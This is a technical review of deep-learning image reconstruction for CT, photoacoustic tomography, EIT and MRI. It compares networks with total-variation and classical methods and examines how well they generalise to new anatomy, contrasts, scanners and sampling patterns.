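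Searching directly for the image with the fewest border pixels would take far too long. The practical substitute is to look for the image with the smallest total variation among those that match the readings exactly:

minimise TV(x) subject to Ax = y.

On a test slice with 9,720 border pixels, total variation (TV) minimization recovered the image with an RMSE of 6.43 × 10⁻⁸ per cm, and no pixel was off by more than 7.11 × 10⁻⁶ per cm. The contrast between fat and glandular tissue is 0.039 per cm, thousands of times larger than the largest error. Since TV can recover these images, lack of information cannot explain another method's failure to recover them.

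### A network that could not reproduce its training images

Sidky and colleagues tested a published and widely used design that combines filtered back-projection (FBP) with a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales. FBP, the classical CT formula, sharpens each view and smears it back across the slice along the paths of its X-rays. With only 128 views, it leaves streaks. The U-Net learns to predict the streaks, and the software subtracts them. The team trained the network for a week on 3,192 slices, used 798 more to monitor the training, and kept ten for testing. They repeated the experiment with slices whose edges they blurred by one pixel, and adapted TV minimisation to the blur.

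| Errors, per cm | Network on a test image | Network on a training image | TV on a test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edges, RMSE | 1.15 × 10⁻³ | 7.90 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.43 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sharp edges, largest pixel error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 7.11 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Blurred edges, RMSE | 6.76 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.66 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Blurred edges, largest pixel error | 0.015 | 0.011 | 7.64 × 10⁻⁵ |

The network's images look accurate at normal contrast, and on the sharp test slice the RMSE is only about 3% of the difference between fat and glandular tissue. The largest error, however, equals that full difference, as if the network had put fat where there was gland or the reverse. Sidky and colleagues also searched the ten test images for the worst 24-by-24-pixel patch and found structures there that the true slice does not contain. They call it a remarkable achievement that nothing worse turned up in ten images,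 but they do not accept the network as a solution.

The middle column is the most informative. TV should recover images with few border pixels, but nobody has specified the corresponding family of images for a trained network. That family must at least include the training images, so a network that inverts the scan has to recover them. Testing this requires no new data and no decision about which unfamiliar images would be fair. A network that fails has not inverted the scan even for images it trained on, but passing is weaker evidence, because a network could pass by memorising its training set without learning anything about X-rays.

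The failure also rules out a wrong prior as the main cause. As far as the TV results can show, only one image of the family fits each set of readings, so the conditional mean is that image and an ideal network would make no error. For both kinds of slice, the RMSE on the training image was 69% of the RMSE on the test image. These are single images, but they suggest that most of the error did not come from the image being new. The network had not found the mapping from readings to image. With noisy readings the test would be much weaker, because even the best possible estimate would differ from the training image.

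Training one network on 2,000 sharp and 2,000 blurred slices raised the RMSE only slightly, to 1.24 × 10⁻³ on a sharp slice and 7.60 × 10⁻⁴ on a blurred one, so a narrower training set would not have made the method succeed. Sidky and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the design and images they tested. They write that more data or another architecture might do better, but that the literature had no method for working out how much more data would be enough.

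### The challenge and the five-step network

Sidky and his colleague Xiaochuan Pan then opened the question to other groups in a contest run by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) in the spring of 2021. About 60 teams took part and 25 submitted final entries (Sidky and Pan, 2022). The simulated breasts had blurred edges and between 10 and 25 tiny bright specks that imitated calcium deposits. A detector with 1,024 elements recorded 128 views, which gives 131,072 readings, half the number of unknowns. Teams received 4,000 training cases, each with the true image, the readings and an FBP image, and had to reconstruct 100 new slices.

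The organisers withheld the exact scanner geometry. An entrant who had it could have recovered the images by TV minimisation, without any learning.

Genzel, Gühring and colleagues (2022) describe the winning entry in *Near-Exact Recovery for Tomographic Inverse Problems via Deep Learning*. They first estimated the scanner's geometry from the training pairs, using a simulated CT scanner with 130 adjustable numbers: the distance of the X-ray source from the centre, the angle of each of the 128 views, and a scale factor. They adjusted these until the simulated readings of the training images matched the readings supplied by the organisers. This step goes from images to measurements, and Heilenkötter's analysis of invertible networks showed that learning in that direction ideally recovers the forward model, whatever the images look like. The fitted numbers therefore represent the physics without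 depending on breast anatomy. A few pairs are enough in principle, though more help if the readings are noisy.

Next they trained a U-Net to clean up FBP images, the same design that Sidky and colleagues had found wanting. Finally they chained five copies of it and followed each copy with a correction towards the readings:

new x = x − λ FBP(Ax − y).

This is the physics step of an unrolled network, with FBP in place of Aᵀ and a learned step size λ. The team initialized the U-Nets with the weights from the earlier training, then trained the whole chain further. The average of ten such chains won with an RMSE of 6.37 × 10⁻⁶ on the 100 test slices. The runner-up scored 3.99 × 10⁻⁵ and the last-place entry 7.90 × 10⁻⁴.

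These scores cannot be compared directly with those from the 2020 study, because the beam, the specks and the test images differ. Genzel and colleagues made a valid comparison by running several methods on the same 125 held-out slices.

| Method | RMSE, per cm |
|---|---|
| FBP alone, with the estimated geometry | 3.40 × 10⁻³ |
| FBP, then a U-Net | 3.50 × 10⁻⁴ |
| FBP, then a more powerful network (Tiramisu) | 2.24 × 10⁻⁴ |
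| Learned primal-dual, an established unrolled network | 1.24 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Five-step network | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average of ten five-step networks | 6.42 × 10⁻⁶ |

The plain U-Net is far from exact here too, and the five-step network has about a thirtieth of its error. The 2020 result was therefore correct about the design it tested, but did not extend to networks in general. Genzel and colleagues attribute the difference to the repeated use of the forward model. They believe high accuracy is impossible without it, though they call this view debatable. The rest of the contest mostly supports their explanation. Four of the top five teams estimated the geometry and used it, and entries based on the raw readings tended to beat those based only on the FBP images, even though the organisers had made those images with the exact geometry.

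Including the forward model in the network is not sufficient, though. The learned primal-dual network also includes it, and its error is about twelve times that of the five-step network. Genzel and colleagues found that starting from the pre-trained U-Net greatly affected the final accuracy. Letting training adjust the filter in the FBP step improved the FBP images but made the finished reconstructions worse, which they take as a sign that the physical part should stay precise and unaltered. The best entry that did not use the raw readings came fourth, with an error of 1.59 × 10⁻⁴.

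After the contest, the organisers supplied 10,000 more slices to check whether the winner was reliably accurate. A few reconstructions had larger errors than the rest, but even these looked identical to the true images. This answers Sidky and Pan's worry that 100 slices were too few to establish reliability. They would want other checks before calling the problem solved in the mathematical sense. The first is whether the network recovers its training images, and another is whether its error keeps falling as the training set grows.

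### Agreement with the readings as a test

Genzel and colleagues also ran a check that does not require the true image. They simulated a scan of the reconstruction and compared the result with the recorded readings. Even the true images did not reproduce the readings perfectly, since the estimated geometry was slightly off. The five-step network's reconstructions added very little to this mismatch, while those of Tiramisu, which works only on the FBP image, added about 20 times as much. When the team retrained on readings simulated with the estimated geometry, which made the model exact, the reconstruction error fell by about half.

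A network that only cleans up an FBP image can produce an output that disagrees with the scan's readings, because no later step compares the two. Applying the forward model to the output gives the readings that image would produce. If the forward model is accurate, a mismatch with the measured readings well above the noise proves that the image is wrong. This check needs only the readings and the forward model, so it also works on a real patient, where the training-image test doesn't help.

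A small mismatch proves much less, as in the two-pixel example. In the AAPM problem, a method could add any pattern from a null space of at least 131,072 dimensions to its image without changing the mismatch. In the contest, the few views and the strong regularity of the slices happened to leave only one candidate, so an image that matched the data also matched the object.

A reconstruction that matches the measurements more closely can be a less accurate image. In electrical impedance tomography (EIT), electrodes around the body pass weak currents through it and measure the voltages, and software computes a map of how well the tissue conducts. The surface voltages depend only weakly on fine structure inside. Denker, Margotti and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Based Reconstruction Methods for Electrical Impedance Tomography*, compared several methods on simulated discs containing one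 to three ellipses. A TV method matched the voltages best, with a median relative mismatch of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, against 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a network trained to compute the image directly from the voltages. But the TV method's average image error was 9.6%, compared with 3.5% for the network.

### What near-exact recovery leaves open

Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their network on images of another kind. The 100 contest slices and the 10,000 later ones came from the same generator as the training images. The group also trained a new network of the same design on a public set of chest CT slices with simulated noisy readings, and it took first place on the leaderboard. That result does not show how the breast network would do on chest images.

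The network could have reached its near-exact score in two ways. It may have learned the rule behind TV, that images consist of flat regions with few borders, which holds for a great many objects. Or it may have learned facts about these particular simulated breast slices, such as their round outline and the attenuation values of the four materials. Tests on slices with equally sparse gradients but different shapes and tissue values would distinguish the two, since TV should still recover such slices but a network that relied on the breast pattern would not. Sidky and Pan note a related limit in their own design. They chose a problem that TV can solve, and solving one that no other method can would make a more convincing case for networks.

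*Benchmarking learned algorithms for computed tomography image reconstruction tasks* (2024) compares learned methods on real X-ray measurements of samples designed to resemble abdominal scans. It states that neither it nor the existing literature examines the loss in quality on actual medical images, and it proposes tests with shifted images and shifted forward models as future work.

### Whether built-in physics helps on unfamiliar images

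The most direct comparison comes from photoacoustic tomography. A short laser pulse heats blood vessels more than the surrounding tissue because they absorb more light, and the sudden heating makes them give off ultrasound. Detectors record the sound, and software computes where it came from. Hauptmann and Cox (2020), in *Deep learning in photoacoustic tomography*, simulated a line of detectors along only one side of the image, so parts of the object leave weak traces in the data. They trained three kinds of network that use progressively more physics. A fully learned network received only the sound recordings. A post-processing network cleaned up a crude image that a fixed formula had computed. An unrolled iterative network applied the forward model at each step.

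They trained all three on 1,000 images of retinal blood vessels, and tested them on other retina images and on vessels from lung scans, which have smoother shading. In another experiment, they trained and tested on a mixture of both.

| PSNR in dB | Trained on retina, tested on retina | Trained on retina, tested on lung | Trained and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully learned | 13.3 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
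| Post-processing | 21.6 | 16.6 | 23.2 |
| Iterative | 28.8 | 18.3 | 28.0 |

The iterative network is best in every column, but its lead over post-processing shrinks from 7.2 dB on retina images to 1.7 dB on lung images. All three networks drew the smooth lung vessels with the flat, sharp-edged look of the retina images. The two networks that used the forward model got structures near the detectors partly right but did worse further away, where the data constrain the image less. This would be expected if the physics steps determine the well-measured part of the image and the training images supply the rest.

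The fully learned network's apparent gain in PSNR on lung images is misleading, because PSNR depends on the brightness of the test images as well as on the method. Comparing methods within a column is therefore safer than comparing test sets across a row. The network's structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.62 to 0.49, and its lung reconstructions looked little like the true images. With only 1,000 training examples, the network had overfitted so badly that it also did poorly on retina images.

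The mixed training set brought the iterative network back to 28.0 dB. Because that set included lung images, the network may have filled in lung vessels from its training, so the result does not prove that the sound recordings alone contained them. The mixed set was also nearly four times as large, which may account for some of the improvement, especially for the fully learned network.

Denker and colleagues found a smaller benefit in EIT. They trained on 2,000 simulated ellipses and then tested on a few discs with other shapes, such as rectangles and triangles. The image error of the fully learned network rose from 3.5% to 7.1%, and it reconstructed a letter L as two ellipses. The error of a network with six physics-based steps rose from 4.2% to 6.4%, and that of a post-processing network from 3.6% to 6.5%. The differences between the three on the new shapes are well within the variation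 from one image to the next. The physics-based network also had 0.7 million weights against 11 million, and Denker and colleagues suspect that this contributed to its better transfer. The error of the TV method, which uses a hand-written prior, rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%, but it stayed higher than that of all three networks. A network can therefore lose much of its accuracy on unfamiliar shapes and still be more accurate than a method with a hand-written prior.

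On real measurements of plastic and metal objects in a water tank, the physics-based network located the objects best, though only slightly better than the fully learned one. All methods failed when the experimenters added a layer of foam to the tank, which neither the training data nor the built-in physics covered.

The physics built into a network can also be wrong. *Towards robust quantitative photoacoustic tomography via learned iterative methods* (Manninen, Gröhl and colleagues, 2025) studied the second stage of photoacoustic imaging, which computes how strongly each point of the tissue absorbs and scatters light. The networks used a fast approximation of how light spreads. Where the approximation was accurate and there were 1,000 training samples, the best iterative network clearly beat a U-Net without physics, whose scattering maps also tended to contain false structure.

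The team then simulated real test objects in three dimensions, but the networks still used a two-dimensional approximation and were trained on only 48 samples. A classical solver with the same approximate physics and a TV prior failed badly. The iterative networks learned to compensate in part, and the most elaborate type was the most robust across the kinds of sample. But none of the networks did well on five objects with much larger inclusions, which change the light throughout the object. Manninen and colleagues conclude that, overall, the iterative networks were only about as accurate as the U-Net. When the physics is approximate, the network has to learn the correction from its training samples, so the correction depends on the dataset as much as a prior does.

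In CT, two unrolled networks with the same scan model can transfer very differently. *Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators for Multi-Rate Sparse-View CT* (2025) trained two such networks on one collection of patient scans and tested them on another, using 9 to 72 views. The new design beat an ordinary unrolled convolutional network by 9.8 dB on average, so its RMSE was about a third as large. Since both networks contain the physics, the gap must come from the learned parts. Keeping the physics outside the network does not guarantee transfer either. In *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026), a plug-in prior trained on digits beat TV by about 3.4 dB on digits but did worse than TV on images of a very different kind.

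## MRI networks tested on new anatomy, contrast and scanners

The network that reconstructed simulated CT slices almost exactly handled only one kind of image. An MRI network in a hospital has to handle scans of knees, brains and prostates, made with different settings on scanners from different manufacturers. Several groups have published raw data from real scans, so researchers can train a network on one kind of scan and test it on another.

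### What changes from one scan to the next

MRI researchers call the grid of raw readings k-space. Readings in its middle measure the broad striped patterns that make up the image, and readings at its edges measure the fine ones. A fast scan usually records the whole middle but only some of the lines outside it. If the scanner skips lines at regular intervals, shifted copies of the body overlap in the image, which is called aliasing. Skipping lines at random causes an effect more like noise.

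Modern scanners pick up the signal with several receiver coils at once. Each coil is most sensitive to the tissue near it, and the readings of coil i are

yᵢ = M F Sᵢ x + noise,

where Sᵢ multiplies every pixel by the coil's sensitivity at that point, F is the Fourier transform, and M keeps only the recorded lines. The earlier fourfold example assumed a single coil. With 15 coils, a fourfold scan of a 256-by-256 slice gives 245,760 readings for 65,536 unknown pixels, which looks like more than enough. But the sensitivities vary smoothly across the body, so the coils record much the same thing, and computing the image from their small differences amplifies the noise. Few patterns are completely invisible, but many are too faint to tell from noise, and the prior still has to supply those.

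The operator also chooses a contrast by setting the timing of the radio pulses, which determines whether fat, water or damaged tissue appears bright or dark. The resulting image types include T1, T2 and proton density. Scanners also vary. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, gathered 17 public datasets from scanners by four manufacturers, with magnets from 0.3 to 7 tesla and between 3 and 32 coils. Stronger magnets give a stronger signal relative to the noise. A network that works for only one combination would need retraining for every other, and collecting fully sampled scans for that purpose is expensive.

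### Knee scans that differ in one respect at a time

Knoll, Hammernik and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the generalization of learned image reconstruction*, tried to find out which of these differences matter. They scanned the knees of 40 patients on one scanner, 20 with ordinary proton-density contrast and 20 with fat suppression, which removes the bright signal of fat. They used slices from ten patients in each group for training and the other ten for testing. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 80 in the ordinary scans and 20 in the fat-suppressed ones, so the two groups differed in both contrast and noise. To separate these effects, they made a third training set by adding noise to the ordinary scans until their ratio was also 20.

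They trained an early unrolled network, the variational network, on each set at fourfold acceleration. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) for one example slice of each kind. Averages over all test slices followed the same pattern.

| Training scans | Tested on an ordinary slice | Tested on a fat-suppressed slice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Fat-suppressed | 0.91 | 0.89 |
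| Ordinary, with added noise | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary and fat-suppressed | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A network trained on ordinary scans left a lot of noise in the fat-suppressed slice, and one trained on noisy scans blurred clean ones and left some aliasing. When the noise levels matched, training on a different contrast lowered the score by only 0.01.

The rule for Gaussian images, under which the best estimate multiplies each reading by p/(p + s), explains both errors. For a pattern with variance p = 1 in the images and noise of variance s = 0.1, the right factor is 0.91. If the noise amplitude quadruples, its variance rises to 1.6 and the right factor falls to 0.38. A network that still uses 0.91 leaves too much noise in the image, and its mean squared error is 1.33 where 0.62 was possible. A network that learned 0.38 and then receives data with the lower noise removes real detail, and its error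 is 0.39 where 0.09 was possible. These errors come from a wrong assumption about the measurement and would occur even if the new images looked like the old ones.

Changing the sampling pattern did less harm. Networks trained on random gaps left faint aliasing in regularly sampled scans, and training on regular gaps and testing on random ones lowered SSIM from 0.96 to 0.95 in the ordinary scans. Knoll and colleagues attribute this to the network's small local filters, which remove artefacts without memorising a particular aliasing pattern. They do not expect the same tolerance for radial or spiral sampling, where the artefacts look completely different.

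To test the effect of image content, the team built synthetic scans from 200 ordinary photographs. They multiplied each photograph by coil sensitivities measured in the knee scans, applied the Fourier transform and added noise. Networks trained on these scans showed the same dependence on noise, but they left clearly more aliasing in real knees than networks trained on knees. So image content matters too, at least when the images differ as much as a landscape and a knee. The study did not test a change from one anatomy to another, which is more common in hospitals.

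Knoll and colleagues then fine-tuned the photograph-trained network by continuing its training on 20 knee slices, a tenth of the usual training set. The extra aliasing disappeared, and the SSIM matched that of full knee training in all but one case, where it was 0.95 instead of 0.96. Training from scratch on the same 20 slices gave worse results. Fine-tuning hardly changed the network's filters and mostly adjusted the functions that control how strongly each filter's response is suppressed. Much of what the network had learned from photographs was therefore useful for knees.

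### Classical methods also lose quality

It is tempting to blame any drop on unfamiliar scans on the learned prior. Zalbagi Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, checked this by including methods that have no training images. They compared a U-Net and the end-to-end variational network (VarNet), an unrolled network that also estimates the coil sensitivities, with two untrained methods. One is the classical approach of minimising

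‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁.

One method uses a transform H to split the image into wavelets, which are small patterns of several sizes. It favours images that need few wavelets by keeping ‖Hx‖₁, the sum of their absolute strengths, small. The other method, ConvDecoder, is a network that fits its weights only to the scan being reconstructed.

The group trained or tuned all four methods on knee scans from fastMRI, the large public dataset collected at New York University. They then tested them on 18 knee volumes from Stanford, which have thinner slices and more noise. They also tested methods trained or tuned on knees on brain scans, and the reverse. For the last test, they used a separate network to pick the 100 hardest of 995 knee images, so that the choice would not favour any of the four methods.

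All four methods lost similar amounts of SSIM in every test, and they ranked mostly the same on unfamiliar scans as on familiar ones.

Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues were surprised that the untrained methods also lost performance, and they attribute this to tuning. The classical method needs a value for λ, and the best value depends on the noise and on how much fine detail the images contain. A λ chosen for knees therefore carries information about knees, which makes a hand-written prior less general than its formula suggests.

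A similar dispute concerned very small disturbances of the readings, designed to cause the largest possible error. An earlier study designed them only for networks and concluded that networks are unstable and classical methods are not. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues also designed disturbances for the classical method, and these badly damaged its images while barely affecting the U-Net's. The test used only ten images, and a search for the worst disturbance may miss it, so the results do not establish which method is more stable.

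The methods fail in different ways despite their equal losses. Both networks trained on knees left visible aliasing in some brain images. The classical method leaves such artefacts on familiar scans too, and the ConvDecoder was more stable here. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues conclude that a trained network may not learn a reconstruction that works regardless of what is scanned. VarNet also failed on the Stanford scans until the group increased their resolution by hand, because it had learned to fill in a k-space of a different size. That problem concerns the measurement and has little to do with knee anatomy.

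### Harder images or the wrong prior

A network can score lower on new scans simply because they are harder to reconstruct. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel, 2022) separates this effect from the loss caused by training on a different kind of scan. It compares a network trained on the old kind of scan with one trained on the new kind, testing both on the new kind. The difference between their scores is the distribution shift performance gap, the part of the loss that better training could recover.

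On the 100 hardest knee images, a U-Net trained on ordinary knee scans scored 0.6861 and one trained on hard images scored 0.6865, so training on ordinary scans doesn't explain the low scores. These images contain more fine detail, which the scan records poorly. On brain images, a U-Net trained on knees scored 0.8521 and one trained on brains scored 0.9187, so training on the wrong anatomy lowered the score by 0.067.

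The 2021 comparison reported only the total drop, which combines the effect of harder images with that of a poorly matched prior or λ. For the hardest images, the whole drop came from difficulty, and no method could have avoided it. The Stanford knees are noisier, so part of their drop must also come from difficulty. Measuring how much the classical method lost to a badly chosen λ would require retuning it on the new scans and comparing the results. The 2021 result is a good reason not to switch to a classical method when the scans change, but it is weaker evidence that a learned prior and a tuned λ are equally responsible for the drops.

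Gilton and colleagues had noted that a network may need retraining when the acceleration drops, and the 2022 study measured how much worse a network does without it. On twofold knee scans, a U-Net trained on fourfold knee scans scored 0.8385, while one trained on twofold scans scored 0.9004. Since the anatomy was the same and twofold scans contain more data than fourfold ones, the lower score was clearly due to training.

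### Adapting a network to one scan

Fine-tuning needs fully sampled scans of the new kind, which a hospital may not have. Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel instead use what they call test-time training, which adjusts the network to each new scan using only that scan's own incomplete measurements.

They begin by changing the ordinary training. The network minimises the error against the true image plus a data-consistency term,

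‖y − A f(A†y)‖₁ / ‖y‖₁,

where A†y is the crude image computed from the readings and f is the network. When a new scan arrives there is no true image, so the software continues training with the second term alone. It sets aside a random fraction of the readings, fits the network to the rest, and stops when the predictions for the readings set aside start to get worse. Without this stopping rule the network overfits the scan.

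The table shows the SSIM of a U-Net on 100 test slices for each of four changes.

| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary network, old kind of scan | Ordinary network, new kind of scan | Adapted network, old kind of scan | Adapted network, new kind of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee → brain | 0.8521 | 0.9187 | 0.9225 | 0.9234 |
| New York knees → Stanford knees | 0.6830 | 0.7164 | 0.7226 | 0.7268 |
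| T2 brain → T1 brain | 0.8506 | 0.9026 | 0.9067 | 0.9086 |
| Fourfold → twofold acceleration | 0.8385 | 0.9004 | 0.9176 | 0.9192 |

The group compares the two adapted columns and reports that the method closes 87% to 99% of the gap. This comparison is generous for VarNet on the Stanford knees. The adapted network scored 0.7247, while an ordinary specialist, a VarNet trained on Stanford data, scored 0.7442. Measured against that specialist, the method closed only about half of the original 0.038 gap. In the other three cases, the adapted VarNet came within 0.003 of the ordinary specialist.

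Fitting the recorded readings also improves the unrecorded part of the image, even though data consistency cannot constrain that part. The group attributes this to the convolutional network itself acting as a prior. Its weights affect the whole image at once, so weights that predict the recorded readings well also tend to fill in the rest sensibly. The result implies that the knee-trained network's errors on brains came mostly from its weights, since the readings and the network's structure together contained enough information for a much better reconstruction.

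A simple mathematical example of test-time training covers the change in noise that did the most damage in the knee study. Suppose every true image is a mixture of d known patterns, each with variance 1, and the noise has variance s. The best method removes everything outside those patterns and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 + s). A network trained with s = 0.1 has learned the factor 0.91. If a new scan has s = 1.6, anything in it outside the d patterns must be noise, so s can be estimated from the strength of that part. A suitable data-based loss then moves the factor to the correct 0.38 without using the true image. This loss works only for a change in noise, and Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues note that other shifts may need other losses.

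The method is slow. Adapting VarNet from knees to brains took 12.9 minutes per slice on one graphics processor, or more than three hours for a 16-slice brain scan. The results also depend on how the network was trained. When the group left the data-consistency term out of training and only added the adaptation step, the U-Net improved slightly on brains, but its score on the Stanford knees dropped from 0.6830 to 0.6130.

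### Training on many kinds of scan

A less demanding option is to train on varied scans from the start. This might reduce accuracy on each kind of scan, because a prior that covers knees and brains is less specific than one for knees alone.

Lin and Heckel compared networks trained on one kind of MRI scan with networks trained on two. They did this for knees and brains, for two knee contrasts, and for scans from 1.5 and 3 tesla magnets. In each case, the network trained on both kinds did as well on each as the network trained on that kind alone, even when they halved the combined training set to the size of a single one. The same was true when one kind had ten times as many images as the other, and for three quite different architectures. Knoll and colleagues had seen this earlier on a small scale, in the last row of their table.

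Lin and Heckel give an example of why a network might handle different kinds of scan when simpler methods do not. If the training data contain two noise levels, the best fixed factor for the mixture is wrong for both levels, but a flexible method can estimate the noise in each scan and use that to choose its factor. The classical method with one λ needs tuning for each kind of scan.

Training on varied scans also improved results on kinds of scans that were missing from the training set. Lin and Heckel split knee scans into six groups by contrast and scanner, and found that training on all six gave better results on brain scans than training only on the group that transferred best. The same held when they trained on other brain contrasts and tested on T2, and when they trained on 1.5 tesla scans and tested on 3 tesla. Adding data far from the target did not make results worse in these tests,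 though it sometimes does in image recognition.

It is less clear why the extra variety helps. Lin and Heckel used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to measure how close each test image was to its nearest neighbour in the training set. More varied training sets contained closer neighbours, and closer neighbours were associated with better reconstructions. A network trained on varied scans may therefore do well on a new kind of scan mostly because its training set already contained similar images. The experiments do not show that it has learned to invert the scan any better.

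The largest experiment used 413,000 slices from 13 datasets. The networks matched ones trained only on fastMRI when tested on fastMRI scans, and clearly beat them on four other datasets. On one of the four, sagittal (side-view) brain slices from the CC-359 collection, VarNet scored nearly as well as a network trained on that data. But the training set included slices of CC-359 volumes cut in the other two directions, so VarNet had already been trained on images from that scanner, probably of the same heads. Another of the four, a set of low-field brain scans, also came from a collection that was partly in the training set. The other two, from Stanford and New York, are more independent of the training data. Lin and Heckel say that varied training often closes only part of the performance gap.

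Lin and Heckel trained networks on brain scans labelled normal for the patient's age, then measured SSIM only inside regions that radiologists had marked as abnormal. These networks scored as well there as networks whose training scans included abnormalities, for both small and large regions. So at fourfold acceleration, the measurements and a prior learned from healthy brains were enough to recover most of these abnormalities. But SSIM is an average, so a high score doesn't rule out that an individual lesion disappeared.

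Lin and Heckel also found that long training can make a network worse on unfamiliar scans without hurting its results on familiar ones. In one test, they trained a U-Net on T2 brain images and tested it on knee images after every pass through the data. The brain and knee scores both rose for about 15 passes, after which the brain score rose slightly while the knee score fell. They call this distributional overfitting and recommend stopping when the gains on familiar scans become marginal.

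### Public images that make the task too easy

All of these experiments need raw k-space data, which is scarce. Finished MRI images are much easier to find, so researchers often download them, apply a Fourier transform, and treat the result as if a scanner had recorded it. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) showed that this inflates scores, because the images have already undergone unreported processing.

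Scanner software often zero-pads k-space, surrounding the recorded data with zeros before it computes the image. This gives the image more pixels but adds no information. If someone later transforms the image back to k-space, the real data sit in the middle of a larger grid with almost nothing around them. Simulated fast scans usually sample the middle more densely than the edges, so they capture far more of the real data than the stated acceleration suggests. With twofold padding, which many scanners apply by default, a nominal sixfold scan was really a 4.1-fold scan under mildly uneven sampling and a 2.6-fold scan under strongly uneven sampling.

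Shimron and colleagues processed raw knee scans in controlled ways, then trained and tested three methods on each version: the classical wavelet method, a method that learns a set of small patches from the scan itself, and an unrolled network. Twofold padding lowered the error by 26% to 42% without any improvement in the methods.

JPEG compression had a similar effect. It discards fine detail, which is the hardest part to reconstruct, and the reference image has lost the same detail, so the error measure doesn't capture the loss. At JPEG's default quality setting, the network's error on an example image was 30% lower than on uncompressed data, although the two reconstructions looked the same. In an earlier version of the paper, *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021), strong compression at fourfold acceleration lowered the error by 39% for the wavelet method, 36% for the network and 15% for the patch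 method.

Finished images usually lack the phase of the signal too, because the software keeps only its magnitude. For such an image, each reading determines the one at the opposite point of k-space, so half the readings are enough. A network tested on these images has to recover about half as many unknown values as it would from a real scan.

In several of these tests, the hand-written prior gained as much as the learned one, so most of the inflation comes from the easier task. But the processing also affects what a network learns. Shimron and colleagues report that methods trained on processed data gave poorer images when applied to unprocessed data. A network trained on compressed images has presumably learned to expect little fine detail in MRI images, and reconstructs patients' scans accordingly. Heckel and colleagues recommend training on raw data where possible and cropping padded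 k-space back to its original size. Where only synthetic data exist, they recommend at least testing on real raw scans.

Some scanners skip lines of k-space and fill them in from the other coils before saving the data, so a supposedly complete raw dataset is partly the output of an older reconstruction method. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, derive an upper bound on the resulting error for any given sampling pattern.

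### Diffusion priors, end-to-end networks and total variation

In 2021 the end-to-end networks kept their lead over classical methods on new scans, but a more recent comparison contradicts that. In *Product-of-Gaussian-mixture diffusion models for joint nonlinear MRI reconstruction*, Nagler, Zach and Pock (2026) trained a very small diffusion model on 5,324 proton-density knee images and used it as a prior, separate from the forward model. One version has about 1,760 parameters, while the VarNet they compared it with has 30 million. The small model's filters cover only 5 by 5 pixels, so it can represent edges and textures but can hardly represent the shape of a knee. The table gives average PSNR in dB.

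| Test scans | Total variation | VarNet | Small diffusion prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee, proton density, fourfold | 33.00 | 36.92 | 35.39 |
| Same, with half as many central lines | 31.86 | 32.16 | 35.29 |
| Same, radial sampling, 11-fold | 33.24 | 20.56 | 34.94 |
| Knee, fat-suppressed, fourfold | 31.47 | 30.28 | 32.06 |
| Brain, T1, fourfold | 33.43 | 32.09 | 35.65 |
| Brain, T2, fourfold | 32.61 | 32.28 | 33.63 |

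On the scans it was made for, VarNet beat TV by 3.9 dB and the diffusion prior by 1.5 dB. On every new contrast and anatomy it fell below both. Its largest failure came when the sampling pattern changed but the knee and the contrast did not. VarNet had learned to correct images sampled along parallel lines with a densely recorded centre, and with radial sampling it produced structures that were not in the reference image. Another end-to-end network, Deep-JSense, came within 2.5 dB of VarNet on familiar scans but averaged 11.3 dB on fat-suppressed knees, where filling the missing readings with zeros gave 26.3 dB.

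Several details of the comparison favour TV and the diffusion prior. Nagler and colleagues tuned both for each sampling pattern and had set aside validation scans from every dataset, whereas the 2021 study tuned its classical method only on the old scans. Nagler and colleagues also used published weights for VarNet without retraining it, and corrected the brightness of their own reconstructions with a curve fitted to the reference images, which do not exist for a real fast scan. On fat-suppressed knees, VarNet scored higher than TV in SSIM (0.77 against 0.74) but lower in PSNR. Still, no tuning detail is likely to explain a drop from 36.9 to 20.6 dB, and the diffusion prior stayed ahead of TV on brains by 1 to 2 dB after training only on knees.

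A prior built from small patches seems to transfer better than one that models whole images. *Patch-Based Diffusion for Data-Efficient, Radiologist-Preferred MRI Reconstruction* (2025) compared a diffusion model trained on patches with one trained on whole slices. Both were trained only on T2 brain images, then tested on T1 and FLAIR images at sevenfold acceleration. The patch model did better on the new contrasts, and its score dropped less from its T2 level. A whole-slice model can learn the overall arrangement of a T2 brain image, which helps only with other T2 brain scans.

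Another approach, similar to test-time training, corrects a diffusion prior for each scan. *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) does this at eightfold acceleration. Its method outperformed an established diffusion method by 1.2 dB when the anatomy changed, 2.1 dB when the scans came from another centre, and 1.6 dB when anatomy, centre and type of scan all changed at once. On familiar knee scans, the gain was slight.

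More recent work has returned to features learned from photographs. *Are Natural-Domain Foundation Models Effective for Accelerated Cardiac MRI Reconstruction?* (2026) inserted large pretrained image models, including CLIP, into an unrolled network and left their weights fixed. VarNet was more accurate on familiar scans, but the networks with pretrained models lost less accuracy on knees and brains, and at high acceleration they were sometimes more accurate than VarNet. This does not conflict with the 2019 knee study, where 200 photographs were too few or too different to remove all the aliasing, because CLIP learned from far more pictures and the unrolled network around it learned from MRI scans.

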